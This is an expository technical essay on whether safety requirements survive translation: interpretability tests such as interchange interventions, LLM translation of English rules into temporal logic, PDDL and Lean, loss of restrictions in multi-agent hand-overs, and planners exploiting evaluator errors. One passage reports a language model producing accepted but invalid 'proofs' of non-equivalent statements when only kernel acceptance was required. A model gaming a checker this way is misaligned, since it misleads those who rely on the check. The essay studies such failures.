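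### An example with 2,000 coin tosses

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem has an approximate version, with uncertainty measured in *bits* (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, then the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Let A be whether most of the tosses in the first batch were heads. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. A satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, but the two may differ if the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about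 A. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about A, given the bias, to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

The limit also grows with the number of observations. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound on how well one can translate the die's bias, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating them as two batches of 500.

A small average uncertainty can be misleading for a safety requirement. In the coin example, almost all of the 0.058 bits comes from the few coins with a bias close to one half, for which the second batch gives little information about the first. Or suppose a person is in cell 14 at one step in 10,000. Before anyone looks at an image, the uncertainty about whether a person is there is only about 0.0015 bits. A guarantee of at most 0.12 bits would therefore hold even if Bob's variable contained no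 information about people.

### Do the robot's requirements meet the conditions?

*Occupied* is not a natural latent for two cameras that show the same cell, because knowing that the cell is occupied does not make the two images independent. They also share the colour of a visitor's coat and the brightness of the lights. But the requirement doesn't need *occupied* to make the images independent, a property called mediation. If each image alone shows whether the cell is occupied, then *occupied* satisfies redundancy, and any variable that explains everything the two images have in common must determine it. *Charge* is also a good candidate for redundancy, because the robot's position and the current into its battery each show whether it is charging.

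The guarantee fails for facts that only one observation reveals. If a shelf hides a visitor from one camera, that camera's image doesn't show whether the cell is occupied. Whether a cell is *reserved*, meaning another robot has booked it, may be recorded only in a database and not be visible in any image.

The condition on the other agent can also fail. A network that detects only orange vests doesn't capture everything that two images of a visitor have in common, so it fails the mediation condition and the theorem does not apply. Networks trained to predict one camera's image from the other's might come closer to satisfying it. Even then, the theorem implies only that some calculation recovers *occupied* from the network's variables. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which variables.

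Retraining usually changes a network's predictions slightly, but the theorem assumes that the two agents' predictions are identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post by the same researchers, concludes that natural latents can fail to carry over when the predictions are only approximately the same. A related post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, begins with the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. It proves that a variable that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each of them. For the robot, these could be the distributions of images with pallets and of images with people.

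### Testing a match by changing the network

An engineer who suspects that some part of a network represents *occupied* can test this. Suppose the proposed algorithm first works out from the image whether a cell is occupied, then stops the robot if it is about to enter an occupied cell. The engineer runs the network on an image of an empty cell that the robot is about to enter and pauses it at some layer. She replaces the values of the part that supposedly represents *occupied* with the values it has for an image of a visitor, then lets the network continue. Changing *occupied* from false to true in the algorithm makes the robot stop, so the network should now tell the robot to stop too. The proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

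The theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for explaining the internal workings of networks. A map τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω turns changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. For every permitted change *i*, the maps must satisfy:

τ(result of the network after change *i*) = result of the algorithm after change ω(*i*)

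Like the model map of a comorphism, τ goes from the detailed description to the simpler one. But the equation covers what would happen after a change as well as what happens in normal operation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that the equation doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition therefore requires a separate group of neurons for each variable of the algorithm, though some neurons may belong to no group.

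Trained networks seldom have such tidy groups of neurons. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function such as a rotation, to the numbers in a layer. They replace some of the resulting numbers and then reverse the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match it to the numbers produced by a rotation.

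### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

What happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different numbers in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
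- In every layer, some set of numbers leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show how such a match is possible. Since the numbers in a layer identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them. After the replacement, the map can produce numbers that make the network give the same output as the algorithm. The map is then performing the algorithm's computation, so the test provides little evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

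Experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that violate the last assumption. In one task, a language model must name the recipient in a sentence that mentions two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. The algorithm proposed for this task has one internal variable, the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a complicated alignment map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random, with 100% accuracy. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complicated maps achieved over 80% accuracy with untrained networks.

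A simpler, linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the numbers in a layer, came close to a perfect match only when the largest language model had finished training. For the pairs of objects, the comparisons became harder to find with linear maps in the network's third layer. More powerful maps matched every layer almost equally well, so they could not show where the network represents the comparisons.

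Some matches were hard to find in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything, all the maps stayed near 50% accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a match exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to learn it.

### Limiting the maps before the test

Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim about what a network computes always depends on which maps one allows. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that physical systems implement computations trivially if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues still accept an unrestricted match as a minimal sense in which a network implements an algorithm, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such match explains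 the network's behaviour.

In one example, a circuit works out in a single step whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. It also compares the objects in the first pair but never uses the result. Someone can still work out whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the unused result agrees with the final answer. A reversible map can therefore match this circuit to the algorithm that compares both pairs, although the circuit never compares the second pair separately.

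Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, which favours maps that use the network's own representations. The experiment with names supports this, because the complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the sentences contained only names that were absent from training. The test therefore has to include inputs that differ in kind from those used to find the map.

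How much a perfect fit proves depends on which maps are allowed. Suppose an engineer wants to read a yes-or-no variable from ten numbers in a network, for each of 1,000 images. An unrestricted map can produce any list of 1,000 answers, so a perfect fit shows only that different images give different numbers. A linear map that answers "yes" above zero and "no" below it can produce at most about 5 × 10²¹ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible lists. If the right answers were random, the chance of a perfect fit would be less than one in 10²⁷⁹. Tests that change the network are more demanding, but they too are informative only if the permitted maps could easily have failed. The engineer also has to fix the limit in advance, because trying ever more complicated maps until one fits amounts to allowing them all.

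It is less clear how strict the limit should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant concepts linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learning a map. It simplifies a network by keeping some of its internal values and compares them directly with the same values in the original. This test is strict, but it doesn't identify which of those values means *occupied*.

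Choosing the kind of map early is even more useful when the network will be retrained. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks through simplified representations, which it connects to the originals by linear maps of limited size. According to the paper, several alignment maps may work even for one network and one algorithm. If an engineer chose a different kind of map after each round of training, the concept *occupied* could appear to be preserved each time only because the map had changed.

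### A linear map can still mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also create false matches. Its example is a made-up rule of English that a man *is* next to the counter but a woman *are*. A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, but it may represent the subject's gender along one direction in a layer and use another direction to choose between "is" and "are". A linear map can combine the two directions. Replacing the combined value with the value from a sentence about a woman then makes the verb plural, as if the model followed the rule. In the robot's network, a map could similarly combine a direction that separates day from night with one that makes the robot brake.

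The researchers found such false matches in real language models using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One less obviously artificial case involved a hypothesis from an existing benchmark, that language models add two-digit numbers with an internal variable for carrying the one. The researchers found a map that let them control the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that got 99.1% of such sums right. Removing the two directions that the map used lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model's addition hardly depended on them. Removing two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%.

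An engineer could run the same check on the robot by removing the supposed representation of *occupied* and seeing whether the robot still stops for people. If it does, the network probably uses something else to detect them. The check isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

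## How faithful is a specification translated by a language model?

In many current systems, a language model writes the formal specification. For example, a warehouse manager types a rule in English, and the language model translates it into an LTL formula, a planning problem in PDDL or a theorem statement for a proof assistant. A solver takes the translation as input, and if it reports an error, the system may send the error back to the language model for correction. The solver's reasoning is exact, but it starts from the translation rather than the manager's words.

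### Four tests of a translation

Suppose the manager types "The robot may enter a cell unless it is occupied", which an expert would write as □¬(enter ∧ occupied). Each formula below passes the tests in the rows above it and fails the test in its own row.

| Test | Formula | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | □(enter → ¬occupied | A bracket is missing |
| A solver can make use of it | □((enter ∧ occupied) → occupied) | Every run satisfies it, so it forbids nothing |
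| It is equivalent to the expert's formula | □(¬occupied → enter) | The robot must enter every free cell ahead of it, and may enter occupied ones |
| It is what the person meant | □(enter → ¬occupied) | The manager also wanted the robot to avoid cells that another robot has booked |

Software can run the first two tests on any request. Testing equivalence requires a reference formula, which researchers have in a benchmark but a manager with a new request lacks. No one can tell from the translated formula alone whether it matches what the manager meant.

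### Planning problems

Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, pairs English descriptions with PDDL problems. Its checker turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, fills in what the goal leaves implicit, and compares the graphs. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), language models wrote PDDL that parsed more than 96% of the time, but only 24.8–34.2% of it was correct on Planetarium.

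*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks problems much more strictly before they reach the planner. It accepts a problem only if it parses, fits the domain's vocabulary and has a plan that the validator VAL confirms. A second call to the language model, the "critic", must also classify the problem as matching the English. If any check fails, the language model receives the error reports and gets up to two more attempts. With gpt-4.1-mini and one worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 58.3% of the Planetarium problems, but only 41.7% were equivalent to the reference. Without the example, the figures were 50% and 26.7%.

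The gap was far larger for problems involving time and quantities, where the system accepted 73.3% but only 6.7% matched. But this comparison is stricter because it requires the same objects, facts and cost function up to renaming, so some mismatches may be legitimate alternatives. Newer language models, gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, showed the same general pattern.

The critic was not much help in judging meaning. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, 13 were right. It had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful problems and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

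Language models do better when they only have to translate a goal, without also listing every object and the starting state. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92% right, and the best reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording.

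### Temporal formulas

Software can decide exactly whether two LTL formulas are equivalent. The tool Spot turns the formulas into automata and checks that no run satisfies one formula but not the other. If it compared □(¬occupied → enter) with the expert's formula, it would find a run in which the robot enters an occupied cell, which the first formula permits and the expert's forbids.

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen domains and tested it with Spot. Of its formulas, 86% were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mistral-7B, a small language model that was given grammar rules and retrieved examples. Its formulas were valid in 92.8% of cases and equivalent to the reference in 38.5%.

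Larger language models are considerably better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real specification documents and asked six language models to translate each one five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that captured the requirement. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better. Only two of the 450 formulas contained a syntax error, so a parser would have caught almost none of the mistakes.

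The hardest requirement, though short, was one that allows an operator to override a system manually except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the attempts to translate it were right. In a typical wrong formula, the absence of both conditions implies that the override is permitted. This doesn't rule out an override when one of the conditions holds, which was the point of the requirement. The robot formula □(¬occupied → enter) reverses the implication in the same way. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the talking or the listening but not both.

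### When do two theorem statements say the same thing?

Language models also translate mathematics into Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem's statement matches the English. If an expert has written a reference statement, the obvious test is to prove that the model's statement and the reference imply each other.

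Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, explain why this test accepts too many translations. Suppose the reference says that 5 is prime and the candidate says that √2 is irrational. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains proofs of both, so a prover can prove each statement without using the other, and the test counts them as equivalent. Better provers make this problem worse because they can prove more unrelated statements outright.

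The problem is less serious for the robot. The formula □◇charge is true of some runs and false of others, so proving that it and another formula imply each other shows that both permit the same runs. But any two theorems of Mathlib are true in every model of its axioms, so comparing their models can't distinguish them.

An earlier test, BEq+, limits the methods the prover may use to derive one statement from the other, but the prover can sometimes still succeed without using the statement it was told to assume. *AIProver* (2026) notes that BEq+ accepts a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the theorem itself, because Lean's automatic methods can prove either one alone. *AIProver* therefore first tries to prove each statement without the other, and rejects the match if it succeeds.

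Li and colleagues instead restrict how one statement may turn into the other. They allow four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as swapping the order of two conditions
- replacing an expression by another that a library theorem equates with it
- changing variables
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of two conclusions

A chain of such steps must lead from the candidate to the reference, and another must lead back. No single step can prove a statement outright. Because a proof script can mention the assumption without using it, a program inspects the complete proof that Lean checked.

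They tested this on ProofNetVerif, a collection of paired statements. Lean could process 1,303 of the pairs, of which 369 were equivalent by their corrected labels. Their search accepted 242 of the equivalent pairs and none of the other 934. BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent ones. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and their search accepted none.

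The drawback is that about a third of the correct translations fail the test because the search finds no chain. Letting a language model look for proofs reduces this share, provided that a program then audits each proof for forbidden steps. The audit is essential because, when the prompt asked only for a proof that Lean accepts, the language model "proved" both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs.

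Even a perfect equivalence test compares the language model's specification only with the expert's reference, so a specification can pass despite omitting a necessary condition if the expert forgot it too.

### A correct proof of the wrong problem

Something like this happened in November 2025 with Erdős problem 124, which asks when every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of a few given numbers. Nguyễn (2025) announced in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on a forum for Lean users, that Harmonic's system Aristotle had proved it in Lean "all by itself". Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct before anyone got excited.

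Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, found a correct proof within hours, but it was for an easier version of Erdős's problem. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website that collects Erdős's problems, or slightly stronger. The fault was in the conjecture's wording. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion.

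The Lean statement parses, a prover can work on it, and it matches the website's text, but it isn't the problem that had been open. A more accurate translator would have reproduced the same flaw, which nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be so easy. Engineers can treat an unexpectedly easy solution as a warning sign. If a planner reports that the robot can satisfy all its requirements by never leaving the charger, the requirements probably need to be rechecked.

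### Why a comorphism doesn't help

A comorphism defines what it means for a translation to preserve truth, but its source must be an institution, with signatures, sentences, models and a satisfaction relation. "Top up your battery regularly" is only a sentence. Nobody has fixed which symbols it uses or which runs satisfy it, so a comorphism can't be applied to it as it stands.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) faced a version of this problem even when comparing a translated formula with a reference formula. The symbols come from the wording of each English request, so a correct translation may name them differently from the reference. The two formulas then have no shared model in which to compare them, so the paper used language models as judges instead.

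An engineer could supply the missing semantics by stipulating that a run satisfies an English sentence if the manager would approve of it. The comorphism's condition then requires that a run satisfy the formula exactly when the manager would approve of the corresponding course of events. This describes a faithful translation well, but no theorem can establish it because it's a claim about the manager. The manager can look at only a few runs, may have no opinion about some of them, and may change their mind. The engineer could instead define the meaning of each English sentence as whatever formula the language model produces. The condition would then hold for every translation, including □(¬occupied → enter).

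Comorphisms become useful once a requirement is in a language with defined meaning. One such language is FRETish, a restricted form of English for writing requirements, which the tool FRET translates into temporal logic by fixed rules. Logicians can prove properties of those rules, but the step from the manager's own words to FRETish remains unproved.

### Requirements passed from one agent to another

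Some requirements pass through several language models in ordinary words and may never become formulas. In a multi-agent system, each *agent* is a language model with its own task and tools, and agents send each other summaries and plans. Suppose one agent writes, "No robot may enter aisle 4 until maintenance has approved the floor," and the next passes this on as "Floor approval for aisle 4 is still pending." The second message omits the ban on robots entering the aisle.

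Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured this kind of loss in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each task, a reviewer correctly identifies an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A language model then writes a hand-over, and an executor chooses an action without seeing the full policy. When the hand-over carried the obstacle forward directly, the executor never took a forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the hand-overs had weakened or lost the restriction, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the summaries had to keep a fixed structure, the figures fell to 27.8% and zero. (One language model wrote each series in a single response, so this was not quite a test of separate agents.)

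Language models lose some kinds of content more than others when they summarize. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scored how well summaries preserved facts and the restrictions on using them, with 1 for perfect preservation. When GPT-5-mini was limited to 25 words, its score for restrictions fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while its score for facts stayed above 0.99. Summaries can also lose expressions of doubt. In *EAIR* (2026), 137 of 146 first summaries removed a manager's hedge, and in one recorded case the final message included a false claim of approval.

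Other experiments found much less loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a strong language model rewrote a brief of twelve facts six times, seeing only its previous version each time. At least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, only 61–82% did. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) also found a large difference between models in simulated bank compliance work. When a coordinating agent delegated tasks to others, Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of the 26 relevant facts it had found, while gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18.

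Differences in the instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng told the language model to pass on the complete brief, while Li and Wang asked the agents only for a report. Wang and colleagues found the largest losses under the 25-word limit, which forces even a capable language model to leave something out.

### Does structure help?

Zeng compared free text with several structured formats, including JSON, a standard format of named fields. The small language model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the brief to JSON. Over the next five rewrites it lost only another 4.7 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for free text. But structure did not correct mistakes. When Zeng changed one person's name to a wrong one halfway through, the error survived to the end in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format.

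Wang and colleagues likewise found that a field listing who may receive a piece of information prevented every leak in 48 trials with GPT-5-mini. When they reversed the field's contents, information leaked in 44 of the 48 trials.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, went further and used a program to check the final decision. One agent copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a small formula for it. The program then tests the decision against these formulas. If the decision fails, the system tries to repair it once, and refuses to act if the repair fails too. The results below are for Qwen3-8B with untampered messages.

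| Form of the hand-over | Decision violates a requirement | Decision satisfies all of them | System makes no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| JSON, no check | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Quotes and formulas, checked | 14.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, with the researchers' own correct formulas | 0% | 60.4% | 39.6% |

Checking the formulas prevented most violations, mainly by blocking bad decisions, but it produced no more good decisions than unchecked JSON. The remaining violations came from requirements that the agent had missed or mistranslated at the start, since they disappeared when the researchers supplied correct formulas. With two other language models, the formulas led to more violations than JSON (11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b). A structured specification can therefore protect a requirement as it passes between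 agents, but only if the first translation is correct.

### Checking the translation with the person who asked

*Back-translation* turns the formula into English so that the manager can read it. Quansah and Bonnah's fixed rules translate □(¬occupied → enter) as "always, if not occupied, then enter", and a manager might notice that this sends the robot into every free cell. The rules are reversible, so the English preserves every part of the formula. A language model could write a more natural explanation, but it may repeat the manager's original sentence and conceal the error. Exact wording can still mislead. For example, "always, eventually, charge" sounds like a schedule but sets no limit on the wait.

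With test cases, the manager doesn't have to read formulas. They could approve a run in which the robot waits beside a free cell and reject one in which it enters an occupied cell. The formula □(¬occupied → enter) would misclassify both runs. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) includes example runs like these in its benchmark. Like other testing, this covers only the cases someone thought of. A finite recording also can't show whether a robot will keep returning to its charger forever.

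Another remedy is to ask for several translations and take the most common one. This requires grouping the formulas by meaning, because GPT 5.2, the most accurate translator in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, often wrote equivalent formulas in different forms. Voting fails when the translations repeat the same misreading. Most attempts at the requirement about manual override were wrong, so more attempts would not have helped.

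Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, make better use of the disagreements. Suppose the manager says "Stay out of cells that are in use", and the language model offers two candidates:

A: □¬(enter ∧ (occupied ∨ reserved))

B: □¬(enter ∧ occupied)

A solver can prove that specification A, which forbids entering reserved cells, implies specification B, which forbids entering occupied cells. If A is strict enough to guarantee the manager's rule, the only remaining question is whether that rule also allows the robot to enter cells that are reserved but not occupied. The system uses a language model to answer this from the manager's sentence and its context. If the answer is yes, the system can enforce B, and otherwise it keeps A. A mistaken "no" makes the robot more cautious than necessary, while a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through. The method therefore aims for one-way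 safety, which allows excess caution but not violations. Acar and Goldweber prove that it achieves this if the language model never produces a mistaken "yes".

Experts judged the results on 20 security rules for Amazon's cloud services. The method never chose a formula that was too weak, whereas majority voting did so in 25% of cases. When the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, it accepted overly weak formulas in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a larger test with 152 rules, the method made at least three unsafe choices, so its guarantee isn't absolute in practice.

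The difference between A and B also suggests a good question for the manager, which is whether the robot may enter a cell that is reserved but empty. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), twelve ambiguous requirements each led to several different encodings before clarification and only one afterwards. Clarification removes the choices that the language model would otherwise make on its own, although agreement between encodings doesn't prove that they are right.

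Clarifying unclear requirements takes time, and sometimes nobody has decided what a requirement means until someone asks. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a project to write formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress. Over ten weeks, the researchers spent about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with an expert. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within 5 ticks" of the system's clock in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience with laboratory dressing experiments, and a translator could not have found them in the original sentences.

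## What does a search procedure do with the goal it is given?

The warehouse robot's route planner generates candidate plans, tests them, and returns one that passes. Most planners can test only a plan's final state, such as whether the robot is at dock 3. A temporal requirement concerns every step, so an engineer using such a planner has to translate the requirement again, into a condition on the final state.

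### Turning a temporal goal into a final state

Suppose the robot must charge after every delivery, written □(deliver → ◇charge). On finite runs, an automaton can track this requirement with two states, "charge due" and "no charge due". A delivery away from the charger puts it in "charge due", and a charging step puts it in "no charge due". The engineer can build the automaton into the planning problem by adding a fact, *due*, that every action updates. The temporal goal then becomes the ordinary goal that *due* is false at the end. A plan that delivers, charges and delivers again fails, but it passes if the robot then charges again.

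*Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) automated this translation for a large class of finite-run formulas. It proved that the automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, so a plan reaches the new goal exactly when it satisfies the old one. The translation adds no actions, so plans stay the same length, but the number of added facts can grow exponentially. A formula that requires 20 errands, in any order, needs an automaton with 2²⁰ states, about a million, because each state records a different set of finished errands. Giving each errand its own small automaton avoids this. On more than 60 test problems, the number of states never exceeded the size of the formula.

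Goals about the past are easier to translate. The charging requirement can also be written as "if the robot has made a delivery, it has charged since the last one". A planner can evaluate this on the part of the plan it has built so far, whereas "eventually" depends on steps it hasn't chosen yet. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) adds only one fact for each "since" or "yesterday" in the formula, and again no extra actions. However, the best known methods for rewriting a future formula as a past one can make it triply exponentially longer, so engineers should write the requirement about the past from the start.

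De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti also show that each run of the original problem matches exactly one run of the translated problem. The two runs differ only in the extra facts in the translated one, and either both reach their goals or neither does. For the given goal, deleting the extra facts therefore works like the model map of a conservative translation.

### Translations that make plans longer

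*Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier) avoids the exponential growth for formulas about the future too, but its method inserts bookkeeping actions between the real ones. *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals* (Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method in detail. After each real action, the planner must copy the automaton's current states, update them one at a time, and then return to normal planning. With three states to update, each real action adds five bookkeeping actions, so a plan of 20 actions becomes one of 120. Deleting the bookkeeping actions recovers a plan for the original problem. Counting them as steps would change the meaning of a formula that uses "at the next step".

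Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, classifies translations between planning languages by whether they lengthen plans by at most a constant, by a constant factor, or polynomially. The updates to *due* are *conditional effects*, meaning effects that occur only if some condition holds, and some planners don't support these. Nebel proved that no translation can remove conditional effects in general while keeping the problem's description polynomial in size and letting plans grow only by a constant factor. Such a translation does exist if plans may grow polynomially.

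Camacho and colleagues also handle infinite runs. The requirement □◇charge needs these if the robot is to keep returning to work. Their planner looks for a controller that runs forever, and must show that the controller's loop keeps meeting the requirement. One version of their translation grows linearly with the formula but can miss solutions. The version that covers all of LTL grows exponentially in the worst case, but it performed better in their tests.

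Violations of the collision rule must be tracked differently because no later step can repair them. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) adds a fact called *Valid*, which is true at the start and required by the goal. An action that breaks a constraint deletes *Valid*, and no action can restore it. The method calculates what must be true before an action for that action to cause a violation. For "move into cell 14", the condition is that cell 14 is occupied. A standard planner can then detect that the goal has become unreachable and abandon the plan before computing the robot's exact movements.

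A task planner's constraints can mention task-level facts, such as which cell the robot is in, but not the trajectory between two states. If a single action takes the robot from one aisle to another, the planner checks the constraint at the start and end of the drive, but not in the cells between them.

### When a plan works only on the coarse map

Planners often work on a coarse map first because it has fewer possibilities. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives an example in which a coarse plan fails on the finer map. An agent must take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. On the coarse map, it takes route A and then either route B or route C. Priority shipments may not use route B, but the coarse map doesn't record whether shipment 123 has priority, so a plan that uses route B may break this rule.

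The finer description includes individual roads, and each coarse action stands for a small program. Taking route B, for example, means driving to L3 and then to the café. Each coarse fact stands for a finer formula, and "priority" means that the weather is bad or the shipment is express. Shipment 123 is express, and express shipments can't go through L3. The plan "A, then B" is possible in the coarse description, but no sequence of roads can carry it out.

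A *sound abstraction* prevents this failure for any plan that can be proven to work from the coarse description. The coarse and fine descriptions must agree on every coarse fact at the start, a coarse action must be possible exactly when its program can run to the end, and the two descriptions must agree again afterwards. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that each step of a proven coarse plan can then be carried out independently, without revising earlier steps. The coarse description in the example is sound, and "A, then C" can be proven from it to work, while "A, then B" remains unproven because the shipment might have priority. A planner that treated the missing information as "no priority" would lose this guarantee and could return the plan that fails.

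According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), planning researchers can rarely guarantee that every abstract plan has a concrete version. If each step of a ten-step abstract plan had a 95% chance of working in the more detailed model, independently of the others, the whole plan would work about 60% of the time.

Even a sound abstraction doesn't by itself preserve the constraint "never enter an occupied cell", because the theorems compare the two descriptions only after each coarse action. The robot could start in a free cell, drive through an occupied one and stop in another free cell, and the coarse record would show no violation. An engineer can prevent this by making "the cell ahead is free" a precondition of every fine movement. Then no program that enters an occupied cell can run, so a sound coarse map can mark an aisle as passable only if a route of free cells leads through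 it.

### Ordering candidates or judging them

So far the planner's test has been exact. A learned network can be used in two places in the search, with very different consequences for the goal.

If the network only decides which candidates to try first, it can't change what counts as success. Proof search in Lean works this way. A language model proposes steps, and Lean's kernel accepts the result only if every step is valid. A bad language model wastes time or finds nothing, but it can't make an invalid proof pass. (Whether the theorem's statement is the right one is a separate matter.)

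Planners have long used unreliable estimates to guide their search. Baier and McIlraith used a planner that estimates the distance to the goal as if actions never made a fact false. The estimate is often wrong, but the planner solved 60 of 64 problems with it, while TLPlan, which has no such guidance, solved 35. The definition of a valid plan was the same throughout.

The guarantee covers only what the exact test checks. If two routes both avoid occupied cells but one passes close to people, a network that prefers short routes may lead the planner to choose the one near people. Guidance that discards candidates instead of postponing them can also make the planner miss every valid plan. This matters most when engineers search for flaws, because an empty result looks like evidence of safety even if the network discarded the one run in which the robot hits someone.

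The second place a network can be used is in the test, where its mistakes change which candidates pass. A network can become part of the test without anyone noticing. The robot's planner applies the rule ¬(enter ∧ occupied) exactly, but the camera network supplies the value of *occupied*, so the network's output effectively determines which routes the planner treats as safe.

### How search finds the evaluator's mistakes

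Suppose a row of 1,000 cells full of shelving stands between the robot and its destination, and the way around is long. The camera network misclassifies each occupied cell as free with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. But the planner considers a route through every cell in the row, and the probability that at least one appears free is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The planner will use the false gap if the route through it is shorter than every other route that passes the test. If the way round were shorter, the error would do no harm. The probability also depends on whether the errors are independent. It would stay at 0.1% if they all had one cause, such as a dirty lens, and always occurred together.

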